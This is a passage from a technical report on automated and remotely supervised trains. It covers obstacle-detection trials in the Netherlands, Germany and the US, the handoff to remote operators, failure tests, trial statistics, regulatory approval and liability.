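In heavy fog on the day of the final demonstration in November 2022, the system detected objects that people could not see, as precisely as before. But a remote operator who checks an alarm in fog on ordinary video will see only a grey screen, and after a run of false alarms may well conclude that this is another one. The operator's desk should therefore show the radar or thermal data that caused the stop. In poor visibility, the operator should never release the train only because the video shows no obstacle.

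The sensors also had little or no view of the track ahead in tight curves, and ProRail left open how the automation should behave there. The simplest solution is to slow the train until it can stop within the distance its sensors cover, as a driver does when running on sight.

The locomotive also stopped for points that were set the wrong way. It recognised their position at 120 to 150 m in 95% of cases, and at 50 to 70 m in 99%. In a yard like this, wrongly set points will not correct themselves, so a driverless train should call somebody as soon as it recognises them rather than wait.

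The driver never had to use the emergency button during the tests, but ProRail still concluded that trains should not run driverless in yards without signals. Drivers have to check the moving blade of the points, and the system could read only the flag on top of the mechanism. ProRail's conclusion seems right, because a badly closed set of points can derail a train even when the track is empty.

### ATO-Cargo: a freight trial with a safety driver

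The Betuwe line, from Rotterdam to Zevenaar near the German border, is a middle case between Rio Tinto's railway and an ordinary main line. It carries only freight and uses ETCS. The ATO-Cargo project (2021–2027) plans to test two automated locomotives there for a year, with a remote workstation at Kijfhoek.

*Human Factors Contributions Along System Development Phases* (Brandenburger, Petersen and Quante) describes about 50 use cases for the trial, covering the main line and the yard, normal and degraded running, and GoA1, GoA2, GoA4 and remote driving. A safety driver will be in the cab in every mode. When something goes wrong, the remote operator takes over tasks such as monitoring, diagnosis, remote driving or clearing the fault, according to DLR's *ATO-Cargo*. The test year can start only when the locomotives have been approved, and the project has not yet reported how they handle an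 obstacle.

The tests of degraded running will be especially useful because the Hengelo trial did not include it. A year is also long enough to include fog, leaves on the rails and winter darkness. A passenger railway will learn less from this trial about time limits, because a delayed container train has no passengers who might climb out.

### ARTE: obstacles on one track, traffic on another

Test drivers in Germany controlled a train with a tablet as part of a larger project called ARTE, which ran from 2022 to 2025. Alstom, DLR and the Technical University of Berlin fitted a 20-year-old diesel train with automatic driving for lines without ETCS. The train read the lineside signals instead of receiving a digital authority, and used satellite navigation to help determine its position.

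In 2024 the train ran among regular services on the 36 km single-track line between Northeim and Bodenfelde, which has ten level crossings and a tunnel. A safety driver and a test manager stayed in the cab. During the final runs in October and December, the train approached signals about 110 times and read the signal correctly each time.

Nobody may put a dummy on a public line in service, so the team tested obstacle detection on Alstom's fenced test track in Salzgitter. The detection worked there, but the track is so short that trains can only run slowly. The Hengelo team likewise used its mannequin only on yard tracks. The evidence on obstacles therefore comes from places with low speeds and little other traffic, while the runs in real traffic were unlikely to meet a serious obstacle.

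Under ARTE's plan, if the ATO fails, either a remote operator or a specially trained attendant on the train takes the tablet and drives, for example to the next station. At an obstacle, the attendant can also get out and look, which makes GoA3 a sensible first step for lines with few staff nearby. The partners have left automatic fault handling for later.

The team gave the tablet's connection to the train a "safety" mode, which broke the connection after a timeout, and an "availability" mode, which did not. Either is acceptable with a driver in the cab, but on an empty train, "availability" mode could leave an operator controlling the train from a picture that is several seconds old.

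### AutomatedTrain: the 2026 demonstration

AutomatedTrain, the German project for driverless trips between depots and stations, presented its results on 8 September 2026 at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). In Siemens's press release, Marc Ludwig, head of the company's rail infrastructure business, said the project demonstrated that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". This slightly overstates the result, given where the trains ran.

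Only one of the two converted trains, the one from Siemens, drove itself. According to the project handbook from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, it travelled at up to 40 km/h from a siding to the first platform at Wegberg-Wildenrath, Siemens's test centre. A qualified driver drove the other train, from the Stuttgart suburban network, on public track. Its obstacle detection worked in shadow mode, recording what it found without affecting the brakes. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026), this train is not authorised to run without a driver on the national network.

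The two trains had almost the same hardware but different software, so a low rate of false alarms in Stuttgart would not show that the driverless train would do equally well there. Shadow mode is still a good way to gather evidence, because it exposes the detector to ordinary traffic without delaying anybody. The recordings could show how often a train would have stopped unnecessarily, but they provide little evidence of how long obstacles stay in front of a waiting train, because the driver carries on past anything harmless.

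The driverless train compares its sensor data with a digital map so that it does not mistake fixed trackside equipment for an obstacle. It still needs a person's decision after every automatic stop. Digitale Schiene Deutschland bases that rule on the current state of the technology, so a later version may restart by itself. That version would need a time limit, and the stops logged under the present rule would help to set one if the sensors keep recording while the train waits.

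In a newer German project, a person controls the train from the start. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) describes remote control of trains in depots over 5G, with obstacle detection as a support system. The plan includes tests with a high-speed train in Cologne and a smaller train in Annaberg-Buchholz. Because the operator is already driving, no handoff is needed at an obstacle, but each moving train needs its own operator.

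### Why results do not carry over directly

A closed metro can treat any object on the track as an emergency because fences, tunnels and viaducts keep most obstacles out. Many of the rest get onto the track at stations, where someone can reach them on foot. An open railway would have more alarms, and people would have to travel farther to respond, so the same rule would leave its trains standing for much longer.

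A remote ore line has no passengers who might climb out, so the limit of roughly ten minutes suggested by SkyTrain's stranded trains does not apply. A controller still has good reason to check the track early, even if the train then waits for a long time. Staff may need hours to reach the train, so finding out late that they are needed makes the wait even longer. If a camera already points at the crossing, the controller can also check it in seconds.

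Open lines with mixed traffic are the hardest case. Obstacles can appear anywhere, so the train has to carry its own sensors, and the range of those sensors limits how fast it can run. A stop also delays passengers and the trains behind. The tests at 20 km/h are weak evidence of how trains would perform on a main line, because the stopping distance from 80 km/h is about twelve times as long.

Some methods could still be used on other railways. Braakman and colleagues suggest trackside detectors for level crossings and for curves that onboard sensors cannot cover, and scanners like Rio Tinto's might suit the three crossings between Hengelo and Enschede. The scanners would need different settings, because a wait that is too long on a Pilbara crossing might be normal in a Dutch town where traffic queues. The false-alarm rate would also change, because the Dutch crossings have less dust and more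 pedestrians.

| System | What detects the obstacle | What the train does alone | What brings in a person | What the person can do | Published time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyTrain | Sensors at stations | Brakes | Every alarm | Check the platform so that service can resume | None; the alarm is the call |
| AutoHaul | Lidar at level crossings | Stops before the crossing; proceeds when it receives a new authority | Alarms and video in Perth | View the crossing on camera | None; one truck stood "too long" |
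| Hengelo–Enschede | Stereo camera on the train | Slows or stops; continues once the track is clear | The operator's own decision, or lost operating conditions | Brake and drive remotely | None |
| Oosterhout | Radar and cameras on the locomotive | Stops for obstacles and wrongly set points | A driver is always on board | Take over in the cab | None |
| ATO-Cargo | Obstacle detection, still to be tested in the trial | No results yet | Faults and disturbances | Monitor, diagnose and drive remotely | None |
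| ARTE | Sensors on the train, tested on a closed track | Detected dummy obstacles in tests | Failure of the ATO | Drive by tablet, for example to the next station | None |
| AutomatedTrain | Sensors on the train, checked against a digital map | Sounds the horn, brakes, reports and stays put | Every automatic stop | Decide what happens next | None; no automatic restart |

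## Testing and approving the handoff

The European trials mostly tested the handoff when everything was working. Before a railway takes the driver off the train, it also needs to know what happens when a call is lost or an operator misreads the picture.

### What can go wrong

The table lists seven possible failures. The safeguards mostly come from earlier sections, and the tests are suggestions.

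| Failure | Possible cause | Safeguard | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timer never starts | The onboard computer crashes or mistakes the stop for a scheduled one | The control centre times every unscheduled stop itself | Switch off the computer while the train stands at an obstacle |
| The call reaches nobody | The data link fails, or an operator has left a desk logged in | The control centre confirms receipt, and unanswered calls move to other desks | Cut the link, then restore it and leave every desk unanswered |
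| The video is out of date | The camera freezes while the link stays up | The train rejects an approval that refers to an old image | Freeze the picture at the camera and have the operator approve a movement |
| The operator clears a real obstacle | The operator expects another false alarm, or cannot see the object | Unless the operator identifies the cause of the alarm, the train may only creep | Mix recorded obstacles into ordinary shifts without warning |
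| The train moves while control is changing | Two desks both hold control, or an old command arrives late | The brakes stay on until the train has recorded one controller, and it ignores commands from earlier ones | Delay, repeat and reorder the messages on a closed track |
| The approval goes to the wrong train | The operator picks from a list of similar trains | The system compares the train's position with that of the call | Have two trains with similar numbers call from nearby places |
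| The train restarts towards staff | The track appears clear when they step back | The call stays open until staff report that they are clear | Remove a mannequin from the track, send no report, and check that the train stays put |

The time on each video frame has to come from the camera itself. If the equipment that sends the video puts a new time on every frame, a frozen picture will look current. The test therefore freezes the camera rather than the screen.

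Failures also occur together, for example in a storm. Seven failures make only 21 pairs, so a railway can review them all and test the plausible ones.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal checking is best for failures that depend on the order of events. A program called a model checker works through every sequence that a state machine allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Useful rules for the handoff include that two people never control a train at once, and that a train standing at an obstacle always moves or makes a new call within a set time.

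Without the reminder suggested earlier, the six-state timer would break the second rule, because an operator could accept a call and then forget the train. A model checker would find this case, which a tester might never try.

The result holds only for the model. If the detector in the model never loses an obstacle for longer than the hold time, the checker will pass a timer that fails in practice when grass waves in front of the sensors. The checker also cannot show that a supplier's software matches the model. Funke uses a modelling tool that can generate program code, which makes a mismatch less likely. Other kinds of test are needed to find out whether an operator recognises a branch on video.

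Replaying recorded stops is the cheapest way to compare time limits. The railway runs new software on old sensor data and notes when each train would have called the remote operator. It can test every update on thousands of stops before installing it. But if the new software would have kept a train waiting longer, the recording may end too early, because the real train had already left. The railway also has to keep the recordings. Funke gives a rolling hour of video as an example and notes that rules on maximum length and automatic deletion differ between countries. The train should therefore save each obstacle stop separately, as far as those rules allow.

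A simulator can recreate the storm in which 60 trains call within an hour and show how real operators cope. Its results are only as accurate as its assumptions about how often trains call and how long each call takes.

Testing the whole process, from the sensors to the operator's decision and the restart, requires a staged obstacle that stays on the track until the time limit runs out. The Dutch passenger trial did not include such a test.

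Supervised running, with a driver in the cab, exposes the train to real animals, weather and traffic. But serious obstacles are rare, and if a careful driver brakes early, nobody learns whether the train would have stopped by itself. The team can recover some of this information by replaying the sensor data from each intervention.

### How little a short trial proves

Suppose a detector misses a share p of obstacles, and the test runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

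p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so p is about 26%. Ten successes in a row therefore cannot rule out a detector that misses one obstacle in four. Solving for the number of runs gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1%, n is 298.1, which means 299 runs.

| Runs without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
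| 2,995 | 0.1% |

From about 30 runs upwards, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

The team has to set the number of runs in advance. To allow for one miss and still support a miss rate of no more than 1%, it needs 473 runs. If it changes the software after a miss, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

At six runs an hour, 299 runs take about 50 hours. The results apply only to the conditions tested. A detector that works in daylight but fails in fog would pass all 299 runs in a sunny week, so testing in five kinds of weather and light would take about 1,500 runs.

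Safety targets are much stricter than this. The European safety analysis cited earlier starts from a target of one failure in ten million hours. To support that figure through operation alone, a railway would need 30 million hours without a failure, which would take the example fleet of 240 trains 14 years of running day and night. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on design analysis and independent safeguards, with trials to check the assumptions.

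### Parallel Systems in Georgia

An American case shows how a regulator can approve driverless vehicles in stages. Parallel Systems, a Los Angeles company, makes battery-powered rail vehicles without a cab. In the design submitted to the regulator, two vehicles carry one shipping container, and several pairs can travel as a group without couplings. Staff give them instructions from a hand-held device or a dispatch centre.

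In August 2023, two small freight railways owned by Genesee & Wyoming applied to test the vehicles on 257 km (160 miles) of track in Georgia. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), or FRA, which regulates US rail safety, agreed in January 2025 after receiving 155 public comments, 122 of which raised concerns.

The railways had asked for 22 waivers, many of which cover equipment that the vehicle does not have, such as cab lights and uncoupling levers. Under others, which matter more for a handoff, staff may disable safety devices for a test, and the railways do not need the usual advance approval of their certification programmes for drivers and conductors. FRA also waived the normal procedure for filing a safety plan for signalling and train control, but it still wants to approve an updated plan before the third phase.

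The Federal Railroad Administration's *Program Approval* (2025) describes seven phases and what the railways must demonstrate in each. The track lengths come from the trade press, including Trains' *Parallel Systems begins testing autonomous car on G&W short line*.

| Phase | Purpose | Track | What the railways must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check communications, traction and brakes | 3 km, no crossings | All controls and test procedures work |
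| 2 | Run further on more varied track | 48 km | Controls work throughout, and crossing equipment detects the vehicle |
| 3 | Test remote capability under direct supervision | 135 km | Remote monitoring and video work, with a back-up if communications fail |
| 4 | Extend remote operation | 135 km | Final validation of the same functions |
| 5 | Upgrade the vehicle | No length given | The upgraded vehicle passes the same checks again |
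| 6 | Run among conventional trains | 257 km | Remote monitoring and video are reliable in mixed traffic |
| 7 | Run groups of vehicles over the whole route | 257 km | The same, with groups |

Each phase needs FRA's written approval. Every control device must have a remote emergency stop, and there must be a way to rescue a failed vehicle. FRA lets the railways decide how long the vehicle may be out of contact before it brakes automatically, but they must document that limit before operation.

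FRA requires staff, called flaggers, to protect every level crossing. Neither the 23 conditions nor the published criteria for moving to the next phase require the vehicle to detect an obstacle. Using flaggers is sensible for a test, but as long as they keep cars off the rails, the programme cannot show how the vehicle responds to a car stuck there.

### The unions' objections

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2024), a federation of 37 unions, asked FRA to either impose further conditions or reject the application. Three of its member unions wanted FRA to reject it outright.

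Distance was one of the federation's main worries. At a demonstration in March 2024, a "vehicle supervisor" sat in a truck next to the vehicle. The operator was at most a few hundred yards away and still relied heavily on the supervisor's reports. In the last two phases, the supervisor could be up to 257 km away, watching over a video link whose delay nobody yet knew. FRA's phases partly address this concern because the railways must validate the video under direct supervision before they extend remote operation, but FRA set no maximum delay.

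The railways had planned to run three of the later phases without flaggers at crossings unless their operating rules required them. FRA shared the unions' concern about this and made flaggers compulsory in all phases.

Some commenters wanted certified drivers and conductors to do the work. FRA replied that the railways had promised certified staff, but that its rules gave them no way to qualify on this equipment. It accepted the vehicle supervisor, who can also make an emergency stop, as an alternative. A second person who can stop the vehicle is useful, but in the later phases the supervisor's view depends on the same kind of video link that the unions questioned.

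The federation also urged the use of sensors that detect people, but FRA did not make this a condition. It also asked for public data and public comment after each phase, including data on cases where the technology behaved unexpectedly. FRA receives monthly reports of anomalies and takes part in each review, but its conditions do not require publishing data or inviting further comments. This seems to be the unions' strongest objection, because outsiders need the number of runs and failures to make even the simple calculation in the table above.

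### Progress since the approval

Phase 1 began in June 2025. Worrell's *Parallel Systems First Commercial Pilot* reports that the vehicle covered 90 miles (145 km) and, by the company's account, passed all safety milestones. Even if there were no failures in that distance, a true rate of one failure every 48 km, or one per trip over the Phase 2 section, would still be plausible at 95% confidence.

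Phase 2 followed in September 2025, with flaggers at 43 crossings. Stagl (2025) reports in *G&W, Parallel Systems begin second round of autonomous vehicle tests* that Genesee & Wyoming expected it to last until the end of that month.

Later reports are vaguer. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), testing was still under way in June 2026. In October, Parallel Systems (2026) announced more than $100 million in new funding, and the pilot was continuing under FRA's supervision, according to Bipsiq's *Parallel Systems Raises $100 Million Series C Led by AVP* (2026). Łysoń (2026), in *Kolej bez lokomotyw?*, dates a test on the 48 km section to September 2026, possibly a mistake for 2025. He adds that later phases still need the regulator's consent.

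None of these reports says that Phase 3, the first phase meant to validate remote operation, has started. For now, Georgia is a useful model of staged approval but provides almost no evidence on the handoff itself.

Another American project is at an earlier stage. The city of Columbia, Missouri, plans to use a $16 million grant to run self-propelled wagons from Intramotev on its municipal railway, according to Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars*. Intramotev's earlier customers used the wagons where federal rail rules did not apply, such as in mines and plants.

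### Rules that expect a driver in the cab

The American rule on crews, eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), requires at least two crew members for most trains as of August 2026. It exempts train operations run by a remote control operator. A railway may also apply to run a train with one person if this is at least as safe as running it with two. The rule contains no similar approval for a train with nobody on board.

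The exemption seems to suit remote driving better than remote assistance. An operator who answers one question and leaves the driving to the automation may not be "controlling" the train under the rule, and FRA would have to decide whether that is so. The Georgia example does not resolve this, because none of the 22 waivers concerns crew size and the point is not discussed in FRA's letter.

Parts of the rule would still be useful for driverless trains. Railways that run freight trains with one person must have a procedure for dealing with a disabled train and another for clearing a blocked crossing when emergency services need it. Both must state who acts and how quickly the railway expects to respond. A procedure for handing over to a remote operator needs to include the same information.

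According to Funke, European rules harmonise automatic operation only up to GoA2, where a driver is still in the cab. Above that grade, many procedures have no common European version. For example, the signaller has to speak to the driver before giving a train permission to pass an end of authority, and the rules do not specify who takes the driver's place in that conversation. A remote operator may need this permission to get a train past an obstacle. National rules still govern emergency communication, so a train that crosses a border may need two sets of procedures.

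### Who is responsible after a handoff

In Europe, the company that runs a train is usually separate from the infrastructure manager, which runs the track. Funke argues that the two cannot share remote operation. On this view, the train company is legally responsible for traction and brakes within the stretch of track that the infrastructure manager protects, and the infrastructure manager's staff could not drive the train, even in an emergency.

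This conflicts with the proposal for an emergency manager beside the track who moves the train with a tablet, unless that person is a certified specialist from the train company or a rescue team. It would also help clarify who lets a train continue past an obstacle. The infrastructure manager would decide whether the line is open, and the train company's operator would decide whether the train moves. But this is one engineer's reading of the rules, and Funke also says that European specifications still have to define the responsibilities of people and companies, among other things.

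The American crew-size rule applies to individuals as well as companies. An employee, supervisor or manager who breaks a railway's procedure for carrying out the rule also breaks the rule itself.

An operator who takes control of a train should not automatically be blamed for what happens next. If the image was frozen, or one person had to handle 30 waiting trains, much of the fault lies with the people who designed or staffed the system. Investigators can determine who was at fault only if the railway has recorded the image the operator saw, its age, the number of trains waiting and the exact movement the operator approved.

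### Measuring the handoff in service

Once trains run without drivers, the railway can replace many of its assumptions with measurements.

| Measure | How to count it | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per thousand train-hours | Include calls where the obstacle left before anyone answered | A worse detector, or more obstacles |
| Share of calls that were false alarms | Use the cause that the operator or staff on site confirmed | Operators may start to expect false alarms |
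| Time to answer | Report the median and the share over three minutes | Too few operators, or calls that take longer |
| Wrong clearances | Count releases with an obstacle still on the track | Poor video, haste or habit |
| Time to move again | Measure from standstill to restart, including stops without a call | Slow recovery somewhere in the chain |

The example fleet, with 15 calls an hour from 240 trains, makes 62.5 calls per thousand train-hours. Wrong clearances are the hardest of these measures to count because they may go unnoticed. Under the earlier formula, the railway would have to check 299 randomly chosen releases and find no errors to support a wrong-clearance rate below 1%. Reviewers who watch the same video as the operator may miss the same object, so sensor data from the next train to pass would be a better check.

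The railway should look at these figures together. If managers reward only quick answers, operators will probably release more trains without looking properly.

US federal rules in the eCFR already require railways with special approval for one-person crews to send the FRA an annual report. The report must give the number of accidents and unexpected losses of communication, the train miles and working hours needed to turn these counts into rates, and the date, place and facts of each event. Calls to remote operators would fit easily into the same format.

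### When to reopen the time limit

The railway should calculate the time limit again after any of these changes:

- new sensors or detection software, which may alter the false alarms and the hold time
- a new line, or a season with different obstacles
- a busier timetable, or passengers on trains that used to run empty
- a different number of operators, or a lasting change in how long calls take
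- a wrong clearance, or passengers who climb out of a stopped train.

The logs can also help reveal changes in the obstacles or the detector. With the 72-second limit in the worked example, about 80 of every 100 calls should involve a persistent obstacle. A count below 70 would suggest a change, because it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The American rule for one-person crews has a similar trigger. If a railway wants to change its operations or technology in a way that may affect safety or undermine the assumptions of its risk assessment, it must submit a new or updated assessment at least 60 days ahead and wait for approval. If this rule were applied strictly to a time limit, a railway with approval for exactly 72 seconds would have to apply again each time it concluded from its logs that 75 might be better. The regulator could instead approve a range, such as 50 to 100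 seconds, and specify the staffing, speeds and detection software for which that range is valid.
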